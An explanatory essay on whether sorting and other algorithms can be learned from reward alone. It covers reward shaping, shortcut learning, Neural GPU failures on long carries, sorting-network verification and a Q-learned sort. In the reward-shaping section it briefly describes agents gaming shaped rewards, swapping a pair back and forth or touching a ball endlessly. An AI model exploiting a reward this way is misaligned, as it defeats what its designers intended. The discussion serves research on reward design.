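# Can Sorting and Other Algorithms Be Learned from Reward Alone?

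## Learning an algorithm and fitting a pattern

An algorithm is a finite set of instructions that solves every instance of a problem, whatever its size. Programmers have written sorting algorithms since the early 1950s. Machine-learning researchers still study sorting because it helps them test whether a system given only practice and a score learns a general procedure or just fits the lists it practised on. The two are hard to tell apart in most tasks, but with sorting, a tester can check an answer in one pass down the list and make the list as long as she likes.

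Reinforcement learning is machine learning that trains by score. The textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* opens with a 2021 passage in which Silver and colleagues hypothesise that maximising reward is enough to drive behaviour that shows knowledge, language and generalisation. Sorting is a small, exact task for testing the claim about generalisation.

### Sorting, and the price of a comparison

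A procedure sorts a list if no item in its output is smaller than the one before it and the output contains the same items as the input. The second condition is needed because a program that prints 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for every input always meets the first.

Insertion sort is the method most people use on a hand of cards. It keeps a sorted part at the left, takes the next item, and moves it leftwards past every larger item until it meets a smaller one. On the list 0.1, 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 it starts with 0.1 alone as the sorted part and runs like this:

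| Next item | Comparisons | Sorted part afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | with 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| 0.5 | with 0.9, then 0.1 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 |
| 0.3 | with 0.9, 0.5, then 0.1 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 |
| 0.7 | with 0.9, then 0.5 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 |

That is eight comparisons. A step-by-step record of this kind, for one procedure on one input, is an execution trace.

Insertion sort is a comparison sort, which means that the only information it uses about the items is which of two comes first. Every comparison has the same result on the list 0.91, 0.93, 0.92, 0.95, 0.94 as on the list 1, 3, 2, 5, 4. A comparison sort therefore rearranges both lists in the same way, and if it sorts one correctly, it also sorts the other correctly.

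The restriction also sets a minimum number of comparisons that a sort needs in the worst case. The possible runs of a comparison sort on n different items form a tree, with the first comparison at the root. Each comparison has two answers, and each answer leads to another comparison or to a leaf, which holds the rearrangement that the procedure carries out. The items can arrive in n! orders (n! is n × (n−1) × … × 1), and each order needs its own rearrangement. If two orders led to the same leaf, the procedure would rearrange both in the same way and get at least one of them wrong. So the tree needs at least n! leaves. A tree that is k comparisons deep has at most 2^k leaves, so 2^k ≥ n!, or k ≥ log₂(n!).

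For five items, n! is 120 and log₂(120) is about 6.9. Six comparisons can distinguish only 64 cases, so every comparison sort needs at least seven on some list of five, and some methods never need more than seven. The bound applies to the worst case, and a sort may need fewer comparisons on other lists. Insertion sort needs four comparisons on an already sorted list of five and ten on a reversed one. The bound grows roughly as n log n and insertion sort's worst case as n², so the gap between them widens quickly with length. For 100 items, the bound is 525 comparisons, while insertion sort can need 4,950.

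### Answers, traces and rewards

A system has to discover more or less of such a procedure depending on what it receives in training. The simplest training data is a set of input-output pairs, each an unsorted list with its sorted version. Training adjusts the system until its outputs match the given ones, but the pairs don't show any of the steps between one list and the other.

An execution trace gives the learner far more information. In imitation, also known as behaviour cloning, a teacher procedure runs on many inputs, and the learner predicts the teacher's next action from the current state at every step. Li, Gimeno and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs*, write the objective as minimising −Σ log p(aₜ | sₜ), where p(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the network gives to the teacher's action aₜ in state sₜ. They found that their networks could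 usually copy the teacher perfectly after very little training. But a pure copy can at best equal its teacher, so they turned to reward when they wanted something faster.

*Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (Reed and de Freitas, 2015) shows how much detail a trace holds. Its network learned from traces of bubble sort, which repeatedly sweeps along a list, swapping neighbours that are out of order. Given the list 9, 2, 5, the trained network swaps 9 with 2, then 9 with 5, which sorts the list in one sweep. It then makes two more sweeps without moving anything, because the version of bubble sort it was taught makes one sweep per item. Training on answers alone would not push the network to copy these extra sweeps.

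In reinforcement learning, a system observes a state, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward, along with the next state. Training aims to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much total reward as possible over time. For sorting, the state might be the current list and the actions might be swaps. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, from Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes the reward signal as a way to communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Here, "reward alone" means that the training signal scores results or states and never shows the correct steps.

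The simplest reward for sorting is 1 when the list is in order and 0 otherwise. This reward is sparse, which makes it hard to learn from because an untrained agent rarely receives it. A random arrangement of five different items has a 1 in 120 chance of being in order, and for ten items the chance is 1 in 3,628,800. Li and colleagues judged learning from reward alone difficult in their setting because of the sparse reward, the long runs and the large number of possible actions, so they added a small imitation term to help.

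### What a shaped reward gives away

The usual remedy, called reward shaping, is to reward partial progress as well, but this can go badly wrong. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a football-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball, which might learn to touch it repeatedly and ignore the rest of the match. Similarly, a sorting agent that earned a point for every swap that put two items in order, and lost none for undoing the swap, could collect points forever by swapping the same pair back and forth.

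Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from s to s′, where γ is the task's discount on later rewards. An agent gains nothing from the extra reward by going in a circle, and any policy that is best with the extra reward is also best without it. They also proved that no other form of extra reward guarantees this without further assumptions about the task.

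An obvious potential Φ for sorting is minus the number of inversions, which are pairs of items in the wrong order. The list 0.1, 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 has four inversions: 0.9 comes before 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.5 comes before 0.3. With γ = 1, swapping the neighbours 0.9 and 0.5 removes one inversion and gives a reward of +1, and swapping them back gives −1. An agent that looks one step ahead and makes any neighbour swap with a reward of +1 will sort any list of any length, using something very close to bubble sort. But the person who chose the potential already knew that removing inversions one at a time leads to a sorted list, and the agent only had to follow the rewards.

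Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, made this precise. Many reinforcement learners keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the future reward that follows from each action in each state. Wiewiora compared a learner that receives the shaped reward with one that receives only the original reward but starts with Φ(s) added to each Q-value. Both correct an estimate using the reward just received, plus the discounted best estimate for the next state, minus the old estimate. In the second learner, the next state's estimate adds γΦ(s′) and the old estimate subtracts Φ(s), which together equal the extra reward the first learner gets. Given the same experience, the two therefore make the same corrections at every step, and under nearly all the usual ways of choosing actions they behave identically. Shaping of this kind is thus equivalent to giving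 the learner initial estimates of which states are good.

The potential determines how much of the solution those opinions contain. At the extreme, *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) points out that the potential Ng, Harada and Russell suggested is the true value of each state under the best policy, which nobody can write down without having solved the task. A count of inversions contains much less of the solution, but it is still a large hint, so a system that learned to sort with it gives weaker evidence about reward alone than one that learned from pass or fail.

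Sutton and Barto would keep such hints out of the reward. Their example is chess, where a program rewarded for capturing pieces might find ways to capture them and lose the game. A similar problem occurs in current language models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answer and the result sets the reward. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) reports an experiment on a scheduling problem whose standard solution begins by sorting the activities. Training that rewarded only the sorting step reduced the model's accuracy on the whole problem to nearly zero. After 30 such updates, switching the reward to the final answer no longer produced any improvement, even on the training problems. This is an extreme case, because the sorting reward replaced the reward for the answer, whereas shaping would have added to it. Still, it shows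 that rewarding a correct first step can leave a system worse at the task.

### A rule that sorts without comparing

A system that scores perfectly when trained on pass-or-fail feedback may still have learned a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the training inputs because of some regularity that need not hold elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the stars were at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when shape was no longer linked to position, because it had learned to classify by position.

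New pictures of the first kind are in-distribution because they come from the same source as the training examples. For sorting, that means lists with the same lengths and spread of values. Inputs from a different source, such as longer lists or lists of closely spaced values, are out-of-distribution. Geirhos and colleagues note that at least three rules solve the star problem on in-distribution pictures: classifying by shape, by place, or by number of white pixels, since their moons are smaller than their stars. They add that no amount of testing on such pictures can distinguish these rules.

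A shortcut for sorting is easy to build by hand. Let the values lie between 0 and 1, spread uniformly, and let the list have n items. About half of the values will then be below 0.5, about a tenth below 0.1, and so on, which means that a value very nearly announces its own place. So put the value v at position ceil(v × n), where ceil rounds up to the next whole number. On the list from the table above, with n = 5:

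- 0.1 gives 0.5 and goes to position 1
- 0.9 gives 4.5 and goes to position 5
- 0.5 gives 2.5 and goes to position 3
- 0.3 gives 1.5 and goes to position 2
- 0.7 gives 3.5 and goes to position 4

The result is correct, although the rule never compared any items. On the list 0.91, 0.93, 0.92, 0.95, 0.94, multiplying by 5 gives products from 4.55 to 4.75, so all five items go to position 5. The other four positions stay empty, and the output fails the condition that it contain the same items as the input. Insertion sort sorts this list correctly in six comparisons.

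The rule is an illustration, not a finding about any trained network, and it works less often than the first list suggests. If the five values are independent random draws, the rule needs exactly one of them in each fifth of the range, which happens with probability 5!/5⁵, or 3.84 per cent. A pass-or-fail reward on such lists would expose its failures at once, but two ordinary experimental choices would hide them. One is to reward nearly correct positions. In a list of 1,000 random values, the rule sends 0.5 to position 500, which is usually within about thirty places of the true position, so the reward would be high. The other is to train on evenly spaced values, because the rule sorts every shuffle of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 correctly.

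Evenly spaced values are common in practice. Li and colleagues made their training lists by scrambling the whole numbers 0, 1, …, n−1, so the value v always belongs at position v + 1. A network that could read the values could have sorted them without comparing any. Li and colleagues prevented this through the interface, which determines what a learner can observe at each step and which actions it can take. Their network received the results of comparisons but never the numbers themselves. The spacing of the values cannot affect such a learner, because it cannot distinguish 0.91 from 1. However, it can still fail on longer lists. A decision tree for five items contains no instructions for a sixth, so a learner can sort five items perfectly and be unable to sort six. Correct behaviour on inputs longer than any in training is called length generalisation.

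A reward that scores only answers cannot determine whether a system learns the algorithm or a shortcut, because both earn the same total on the training lists. The outcome must depend on something else, such as the range of training inputs, the interface, or the design of the network. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network could not have taken the shortcut based on position that their fully connected network took, because it processes every region of a picture in the same way.

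### Four things that "it learned to sort" can mean

The weakest claim is that the system gives right answers on inputs like those it was trained on. A high score on new lists from the training distribution supports only this claim. The value-to-position rule would also score well if those lists were evenly spaced.

A much stronger claim is that the learned procedure gives right answers on all inputs. For a small, fixed number of items, this can be checked in full, since a deterministic comparison sort faces only 24 orders of four different items and 120 of five. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025) reports 100 per cent accuracy on four items for a language model that learned by reward to issue compare and swap actions. Reaching this after only about 70 training steps is impressive, but the result covers only four items. No set of tests can cover lists of every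 length, and random tests can miss rare failures however many are run. Reed and de Freitas's network trained on 1,216 bubble-sort traces for lists of 2 to 20 single-digit numbers and then sorted lists of up to about 60, whereas a standard sequence-to-sequence network with the same number of examples failed beyond 25. (The two networks differed in design as well as in training signal, so the gap cannot be attributed to the traces alone.) From length 60 onwards, its sweeps began to take the wrong number of steps. The network had clearly learned more than a fit to lists of up to 20 numbers, but it had not learned bubble sort, which works at any length.

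A system can give the right answer on every input and still be slow, and Li and colleagues treat correctness and efficiency as separate goals. The third thing people may mean by learning an algorithm is that the system's running time grows no faster than a good algorithm's. Testing this requires counting operations over a range of list lengths. In *AlgoPilot* (2025), an agent trained by reward used fewer comparisons and swaps than quicksort, a standard fast method, on the smaller lists tested, but more on the larger ones. A test on small lists alone would have suggested that the agent was more efficient than quicksort.

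The last and most specific claim is that the system carries out the same internal steps as a named algorithm. No number of outputs can establish this. If the items are all different, each list has exactly one sorted version, so insertion sort, bubble sort, merge sort and every other correct method give the same output. Equal items that carry other data can reveal a little about the method. Insertion sort keeps two cards of the same rank in their original order, while selection sort, which repeatedly picks out the smallest remaining item, may not. This rules out some methods but doesn't identify a single one. Operation counts have the same weakness, since the counts for merge sort and heapsort both grow as n log n.

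Records of a network's operations are better evidence of which algorithm it learned. *Neural Logic Machines* (2019) describes networks that learned from reward to sort by choosing pairs of items to swap. Across different random seeds and training settings, some of the learned procedures could be read as selection sort and others as bubble sort. The *AlgoPilot* agent sorted lists of 6, 8 and 10 items with a success rate close to 100 per cent, but its developers could recognise no algorithmic pattern in its operations. Even a perfect match with a known algorithm would cover only the moves made through the interface, and a network may choose the same swap as insertion sort for an unrelated reason. A network that turns a list into an answer in one pass makes no visible comparisons or swaps, so evidence about its steps has to come from its internal activity.

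## Random test inputs and the failures of the Neural GPU

Most claims that a system has learned an algorithm rest on tests with random inputs. A trained sorter that makes no mistakes on 100 random lists may still fail on others, but the test limits how often it is likely to fail. If it fails on a fraction p of lists drawn in this way, it sorts N independent lists correctly with probability (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.03 and N = 100, this is 0.048, so a sorter that fails on 3 per cent of lists has slightly less than a one in twenty chance of passing the test. Statisticians therefore call 3 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate.

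For other test sizes, solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Forty lists sorted without a mistake give a bound of about 7 per cent, and ten give a weaker bound of 26 per cent. Experiments on learned sorters have used test sets of both sizes. A bound of one in a million requires about three million lists.

The bound also applies only to lists drawn from the same source as the test lists. A perfect score on random lists of 20 numbers gives no bound for lists of 30, and it doesn't rule out failures on particular lists of 20. A random list of 20 different numbers has about a 1 in 2.4 × 10^18 chance of being in reverse order, so a sorter could fail on every reversed list and its failure rate on random lists would hardly change.

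An algorithm has to be right on those lists too. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) calls this stricter standard exact learning and argues that a learner can do badly at it while doing well at statistical learning. It also proves a lower bound on the number of examples a statistical learner needs before it makes real progress on exact learning. The bound applies to transformers (the networks behind current language models) trained with gradient methods.

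### Perfect scores at 2,000 bits

The Neural GPU, a neural network, passed very demanding random tests but later turned out to fail on simple inputs. Kaiser and Sutskever designed it to learn arithmetic from short examples and then handle numbers of any length (*Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, 2015). It learns from input-output pairs rather than reward, but as with systems trained on reward, its training never includes the steps of the algorithm.

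The network writes the whole input into a grid of numbers, with one column for each symbol. It updates the grid repeatedly, computing each column's new contents from its old contents and those of its neighbours. Every column uses the same weights, so a network with only about 30,000 parameters can run on an input of any length. The number of updates equals the length of the input, so longer inputs get more computation and information has time to travel from one end to the other.

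Kaiser and Sutskever trained the network on binary numbers of up to 20 bits, starting with short ones and moving to longer ones as it mastered each length. They compared it on addition with two other networks, one with a stack as extra memory and one a standard recurrent network (an LSTM with attention). The table gives the share of sums in which every bit of the answer was right.

| Length of the numbers | Neural GPU | Stack network | LSTM with attention |
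|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 bits | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| 100 bits | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| 200 bits | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,000 bits | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The Neural GPU again made no mistakes on multiplication problems of up to 2,000 bits, while the LSTM could not learn even the 20-bit training problems. The Neural GPU also learned a limited form of sorting. After training on strings of up to 41 zeros and ones, it sorted strings of up to 4,001 without an error. Kaiser and Sutskever describe this as a counting task, since a network that has counted the zeros can write out the answer.

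Not every training run gave such a network. Each reported result came from a search over 729 runs with different settings and random seeds, and usually only a few of them worked at 2,000 bits. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) measured this more systematically, training each version of the network with about 15 seeds on each of 13 tasks. In their version with 256 filters, which was larger than the original, every run got its error on the training data below 1 per cent. Only 53 per cent of the runs did so on longer inputs, so the training error could not be used to tell which runs would generalise.

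### Long carries

Price and colleagues then examined more closely the networks that did generalise. Their addition networks gave fully correct answers on more than 99 per cent of random inputs much longer than those in training, but failed on sums with long carries.

To add 0111 and 0001 in binary, one starts at the right, where 1 + 1 gives 0 and a carry of 1. In the next column, 1 + 0 plus the carry again gives 0 and a carry, and the same happens in the column after that. The carry stops in the leftmost column, which holds two zeros, and the answer is 1000. In general, a column with two 1s starts a carry, a column with one 1 passes an incoming carry on, and a column with two 0s stops it. (If a carry reaches a column with two 1s, that column sends out a carry anyway, so the old one ends there and a new one begins.)

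When two random binary numbers are added, a column has two 1s, which start a carry, with probability 1/4, and exactly one 1, which passes a carry on, with probability 1/2. A carry covers at least k columns, including the one where it starts, if the next k − 1 columns all pass it on. The probability that such a carry starts in a given column is therefore 1/4 × (1/2)^(k−1) = 1/2^(k+1). A sum of two n-bit numbers has n columns, so the expected number of these carries is at most n/2^(k+1). For 100-bit numbers and carries of at least 30 columns, that is about 5 in 100 million. The probability that a million random sums include even one such carry is below 5 per cent.

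Testing on longer random numbers does little to expose failures on long carries. Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann showed in 1946 that the expected length of the longest carry in a random n-bit sum is at most log₂ n, as Beigel, Gasarch and colleagues recount in *Addition in log2 n + O(1) Steps on Average*. *Analysis of Carry Propagation in Addition* (Pippenger, 2001) confirms by elementary methods that it stays within a constant of log₂ n, which is about 4 for 20-bit numbers and 11 for 2,000-bit numbers. A random 2,000-bit sum is 100 times as long as the longest sums in training, but its longest carry is usually shorter than the longest possible in a 20-bit sum. Fewer than one in 1,000 random 2,000-bit sums have a carry of 20 columns or more, so a network that failed on all of those could easily get a perfect score at that length.

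Price and colleagues found that their binary networks typically failed once a carry had to pass through more than about 20 columns, while most of their decimal networks became unreliable after six. This is partly because long carries are much rarer in decimal training data than in binary data. A decimal column passes a carry on only if its two digits add up to nine, which happens one time in ten.

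Price and colleagues also trained a decimal addition network with 1,121 different seeds and recorded the carry length at which each one began to fail more than half the time. This limit was between 7 and 9 digits for 94 per cent of the networks. Another 5.5 per cent had a limit of at least 33, and the best reached 112. Random tests could hardly have told these groups apart, because a carry of seven or more columns occurs only about once in 22,000 random sums of 100-digit numbers. The few good networks show that the design can carry much further than it usually learns to. But a rough extrapolation suggested that finding a network with a limit of 1,000 digits would take 200 million training runs.

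Multiplication failed in odder ways. One network made errors on fewer than 1 per cent of random 100-digit problems and correctly gave 4 for 2 × 2, but when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it, the network gave a long number containing a run of 3s. It also got padded versions of 2 × 1, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4 wrong, although it got padded 3 × 3 and 3 × 5 right. One model trained on random digits failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs of padded single digits. The extra zeros don't change the answer, but a network trained on random digits is very unlikely to have seen them, since a random 100-digit string has a 1 in 10^99 chance of beginning with 99 zeros.

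Networks trained with different seeds failed on different padded digits, so Price and colleagues concluded that averaging several networks would remove those errors. Averaging would not help on sums with long carries, because all the networks failed on them.

Later versions of the Neural GPU trained more dependably. Freivalds and Liepins (2017), in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, cut the training needed for binary multiplication from 30,000 steps to 800. All their trained models had less than 1 per cent error on inputs 100 times longer than those in training, whereas only some seeds of the earlier design worked. This doesn't settle whether the networks had learned to multiply, because long carries are rare in random inputs, and a model could fail on all of them and still have an error rate below 1 per cent.

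### One set of problems, drawn in two ways

Long carries are unusual inputs, but a network can also fail on ordinary problems when the method of generating them changes. Zhang, Li and colleagues showed this in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022), using BERT, a language model from 2018, and a set of simple logic problems.

Each problem gives some facts, such as "Alice is smart", and some rules, such as "if smart and cautious, then sad". The task is to decide whether another fact follows. A short algorithm always finds the answer by applying every rule whose conditions hold, adding the conclusions to the facts, and repeating until nothing new appears. Zhang and colleagues worked out by hand a set of weights that makes BERT carry out this algorithm, and the resulting network solved every problem that needed up to ten steps. So if BERT failed to learn the algorithm, lack of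 capacity could not be the cause.

The researchers generated the training problems in two ways. One method picked facts and rules at random and then worked out which conclusions followed. The other first chose at random which statements would be true and then picked facts and rules consistent with that choice. Both methods could produce every problem in the set, but with different probabilities. For each method, they generated 560,000 problems needing zero to six steps of reasoning and trained BERT on part of them.

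The model trained on problems from the rules-first method scored 95.5 per cent on new problems from that method, even when the answer took six steps. On six-step problems from the other method, it scored 57.3 per cent, not much better than guessing between true and false. The model trained on the other method did even worse in the reverse test, scoring 53.0 per cent on rules-first problems of only two steps. Switching methods did not make the problems longer or change their vocabulary or the correct procedure for solving them.

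Part of the explanation was a shortcut based on the number of rules. The more rules a problem has, the more conclusions follow from it. The answer was "true" for about half of the rules-first problems with 38 rules and for 92.7 per cent of those with 80. A model can therefore do fairly well by counting rules. When Zhang and colleagues tested the model on problems in which the link between the number of rules and the answer was largely absent, its six-step accuracy fell from 95.5 to 88.3 per cent. A model trained on such balanced problems from the start scored 68.1 per cent on the other method's six-step problems, compared with 57.3 per cent for the original.

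That still leaves most of the gap unexplained. The researchers identified other regularities, such as the number of facts and the average length of the rules, but removing several at once soon means throwing away most of the problems generated. Training on problems from both methods did not solve the difficulty either. The resulting model scored at least 95 per cent on the mixture at every depth, but only 55.2 per cent on six-step problems from a slightly altered version of the second method.

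Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. If reasoning means a procedure that works on every problem in the set, the results support them. The rules-first model stayed above 99 per cent on the other method's problems of up to two steps, so what it had learned was of some use outside its training distribution. But a researcher who had tested it only on fresh problems from the method used in training would have reported near-perfect reasoning at every depth. Even when a test could in principle contain every problem, the result depends on how likely each problem is to appear. Generating the same problems in a second way is an easy check for this.

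### A sorter that fails on one list in 12,870

For some sorting procedures, a tester doesn't need random lists. A sorting network (unrelated to neural networks) makes a fixed sequence of comparisons, regardless of the results of earlier ones. Each comparison looks at the items in two given positions and puts the smaller one in the left position.

By the zero-one principle, such a network correctly sorts every list of n items if it correctly sorts every string of n zeros and ones. Parberry notes in *On the Computational Complexity of Optimal Sorting Network Verification* that strings already in order need no test, which leaves 2^n − n − 1 to check. For 16 items, that means testing 65,519 strings instead of the 20.9 trillion possible orders.

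To prove this, suppose the network sorts some list incorrectly, leaving a larger item b before a smaller item a. Now replace every item no larger than a with 0 and every item larger than a with 1, and run the network again. The replacement never reverses the order of two items, and if it makes them equal, it doesn't matter which goes to the left. The new output is therefore the old output with the same replacement, so it has a 1 where b was, before the 0 where a was. So a network that fails on some list also fails on some string of zeros and ones.

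The argument doesn't hold for a neural network, which can do much more with its inputs than take the smaller and the larger of two. A program that counts the zeros in a string and prints that many zeros, followed by ones, passes all 65,519 tests but can't sort 3, 1, 2. So the Neural GPU's perfect record on strings of zeros and ones is no evidence that a similar network could learn to sort numbers.

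The principle also does not cover a learner that only compares and swaps but chooses each comparison based on earlier results. Suppose such a learner makes a mistake only after finding that a is smaller than b and b is smaller than c. With only zeros and ones, the first result means that b is 1, so b cannot be smaller than c. No string of zeros and ones would therefore trigger the mistake. A full check of such a learner still requires testing every order of the items, which means 20.9 trillion orders for 16 items.

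Sorting networks also show how rare a failure can be. For every string of zeros and ones that is not already in order, there is a network that sorts all the other strings and fails on that one. Parberry credits a method of building them to a 1987 conference paper by Moon-Jung Chung and Bala Ravikumar, who later published *Bounds on the size of test sets for sorting and related networks* (1990). He also gives a simpler design, which for 16 items works like this:

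- Find the smallest of the first eight items and set it aside in the leftmost position.
- Sort the other 15 items.
- Move the item that was set aside to the right, past any smaller items, but by no more than seven places.

The limit of seven is nearly always enough. The item set aside is no larger than any item in the first half of the original list, so it may have to pass only items from the second half. It has to pass all eight of them only if every item in the second half is smaller than every item in the first. In that case it stops one place too early, leaving two neighbours in the output in the wrong order. Among strings of zeros and ones, this happens only for eight ones followed by eight zeros.

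For a random list of 16 different items, the network fails when the eight largest items occupy the first eight positions. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight positions out of 16, all equally likely, so the failure rate is 1 in 12,870. A test on 100 random lists has a 0.8 per cent chance of revealing the fault. A tester would need about 38,600 lists to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

A single reversed list reveals the fault, since the eight largest items then come first. But another network could fail only on some other arrangement of eight ones, which a reversed list would not test. Because each of the 65,519 strings has a network that fails on it alone, testing with any smaller set of them will miss some faulty network. Faster methods that inspect the network's structure are also unlikely to work in every case. Chung and Ravikumar proved that deciding whether a network sorts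 is co-NP-complete, so no method can do it quickly for all networks unless P = NP, which nearly all computer scientists doubt. Parberry showed that the problem stays this hard even for networks that are fairly close to the fastest possible.

### Tests for a learned sorter

Most learned sorters therefore can't be fully proved correct, but a tester can do much better than draw more lists from the training distribution. Lists of several longer lengths are an obvious addition, since Reed and de Freitas's network began to fail only at about three times its training length. But random lists of any length are all disordered to a similar degree. A list of 100 different items has 4,950 pairs, and in almost every random list between 2,000 and 3,000 of them are in the wrong order. A sorted list has none in the wrong order, and a reversed list has all 4,950. Random tests practically never reach either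 extreme, so the tester has to add reversed lists, sorted lists, and sorted lists with one or two items out of place. The tests should also include lists with the two halves swapped, because these catch the faulty 16-item network above.

Changing the values tests whether the system sorts by comparing items. A comparison sort makes the same moves after 10 million is added to every item, or after all the items are squeezed into a tiny interval. If the moves change, the tester can tell, without knowing the correct answer, that the system is using the values in some other way.

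*SortBench* (Herbold, 2025) applied tests of this kind to seven language models of early 2025, asking each to sort lists of 2 to 256 items. The basic tasks used ordinary English words and numbers from 0 to 1,000. The advanced tasks included numbers between 10,000,000 and 10,001,000, numbers between 0 and 0.0001, negative numbers, random strings of letters, and number words to sort alphabetically. Every model scored lower on the advanced tasks. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 0.931 to 0.852, where 1 is perfect. The best model, o3-mini, fell only from 0.984 to 0.963, but it often converted the number words to numerals and sorted those instead.

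These scores give credit for partly correct answers, so they are hard to interpret as evidence that a system has learned an algorithm. Under Herbold's formula, a system that returned every list of 16 items with two neighbours exchanged would score about 0.98 without sorting a single list correctly. His benchmark also has only ten lists for each task and length, so sorting all ten correctly at one length would not rule out a failure rate of up to 26 per cent. The share of lists that a system gets completely right is a more useful measure of whether it has learned to sort.

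The output must also contain the right items. Herbold scored this separately and found that all seven models dropped items from long lists and added new ones. Duplicates make this check harder to pass, because a system has to return each item the right number of times. They can also keep a sorter from finishing. An agent that swaps two neighbours unless the left one is smaller will sort any list of distinct items, but it will keep swapping two equal neighbours forever.

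Hand-picked lists reveal only the failures that somebody thought of, so the tester should also search for others. For short lists, the search can cover every order, with and without ties. For longer ones, a program can start from a random list, make small changes, and keep the changes that make the sorter take more steps or leave more pairs out of order. The tester can also train several copies with different seeds and look for lists on which they disagree, since at least one copy must be wrong on each such list. Agreement is weaker evidence, because copies can share a failure, as all the Neural GPUs did on long carries.

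After finding failures on long carries, Price and colleagues added similar cases to the training data and retrained the networks. Their training numbers had 20 digits, so the longest carry they could include was 20 digits. The retrained networks usually got carries of that length right but still failed on carries of 30 digits.

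## Sorting and tape tasks learned by Q-learning

A learner much simpler than the Neural GPU used Q-learning, one of the oldest reinforcement learning methods, to produce a program that sorts lists of a thousand numbers. It was trained by reward on a single list of four numbers, and its success depended heavily on what it could observe.

### The update rule

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a Q-value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, an estimate of the total reward from taking a now and the best known actions afterwards. When the agent takes the action, it receives a reward r, arrives in a new state s′, and changes the estimate:

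Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves at each visit, and γ is the discount factor for later rewards.

Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, all estimates start at zero, and stopping in a certain state gives a reward of 100. The estimate for stopping there is 50 after the first visit, 75 after the second, and close to 100 after a few more. The action that led to this state gave no reward, but its estimate climbs towards 0.9 × 100 = 90, and the estimate for the action before that climbs towards 81. Over many runs, a reward at the end spreads backwards to the actions that led to it.

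### A sort learned from four numbers

White, Martinez and Rudolph applied this method to sorting in *Generating a novel sort algorithm using Reinforcement Programming* (2010) and gave a fuller account in *Automatic Algorithm Development Using New Reinforcement Programming Techniques* (2012). Their agent, RPSort, has three index variables, i, j and k, which start at 0 and point to positions 0 to len − 1 in a list of length len. The agent has nine actions. It can add one to any index, set any index to 0, swap the items at i and j, or stop. The ninth action does nothing and serves only as the "last action" at the start of a run.

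The agent is given its last action and nine yes-or-no flags: whether each index is 0, whether each equals len, whether i < j, whether i > j, and whether list[i] > list[j]. It never receives the items or the values of the indices.

The agent receives a reward of 100 for stopping on a sorted list and a penalty for stopping on an unsorted one. A swap earns 10 if i is to the left of j and the two items end up in the right order, and any other swap brings a penalty of 10. Moving an index earns nothing. The paper's table of rewards lists the penalty for stopping too early as 100, but the experiments used about 160. The size of this penalty matters because the flags can look the same whether or not the list is sorted. If the list is sorted on a fraction p of the visits to some state, stopping there earns 100p − 100(1 − p) on average with the smaller penalty, which is positive when p exceeds one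 half. With a penalty of 160, p must exceed 62 per cent, so the agent has less reason to stop when the list may be unsorted.

Training began with a single list, 4, 3, 2, 1, and the agent chose at least half of its actions at random. White and colleagues then ran the learned policy on all 24 orders of four items. If it failed on one, they added that list to the training set and trained again. In 90 to 95 per cent of runs, the reversed list was enough by itself. With the best settings, a similar share of runs converged within 200,000 iterations. Lists of three items were too short to produce a general sort, while lists longer than four led to nearly the same program. To check that the agent had not found a solution by chance, the researchers also generated a billion random policies over the same states, none of which sorted all the lists of four.

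The most common policy covered 226 states, but only 17 of them come up when it runs, and it makes no use of k. White and colleagues translated it into a program, which sweeps along the list like this:

- Start a pass with i at 0 and j at 1.
- If item i is larger than item j, swap them.
- If not, advance i if the last action advanced j. Otherwise advance j.
- When j runs off the end of the list, advance i once more. If i has now run off the end too, stop. If not, start another pass.
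- If i is still at 0 when j runs off the end, skip the extra step and start another pass at once.

On the list 2, 3, 1, leaving out the moments when i and j point to the same item, the program does the following:

| Pass | Comparisons and swaps | Final value of i | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 stay, 3 and 1 change places | 2 | 2, 1, 3 |
| 2 | 2 and 1 change places, 1 and 3 stay, 2 and 3 stay | 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
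| 3 | 1 and 2 stay, 2 and 3 stay | 3, so the program stops | 1, 2, 3 |

The agent uses the position of i, instead of a flag, to track whether it has made a swap during the current pass. Until the first swap, i and j move along the list together as the agent compares each pair of neighbours. After a swap, j moves ahead alone, and i cannot catch up before the pass ends. The program therefore stops only after a pass without swaps, when every pair of neighbours is in order.

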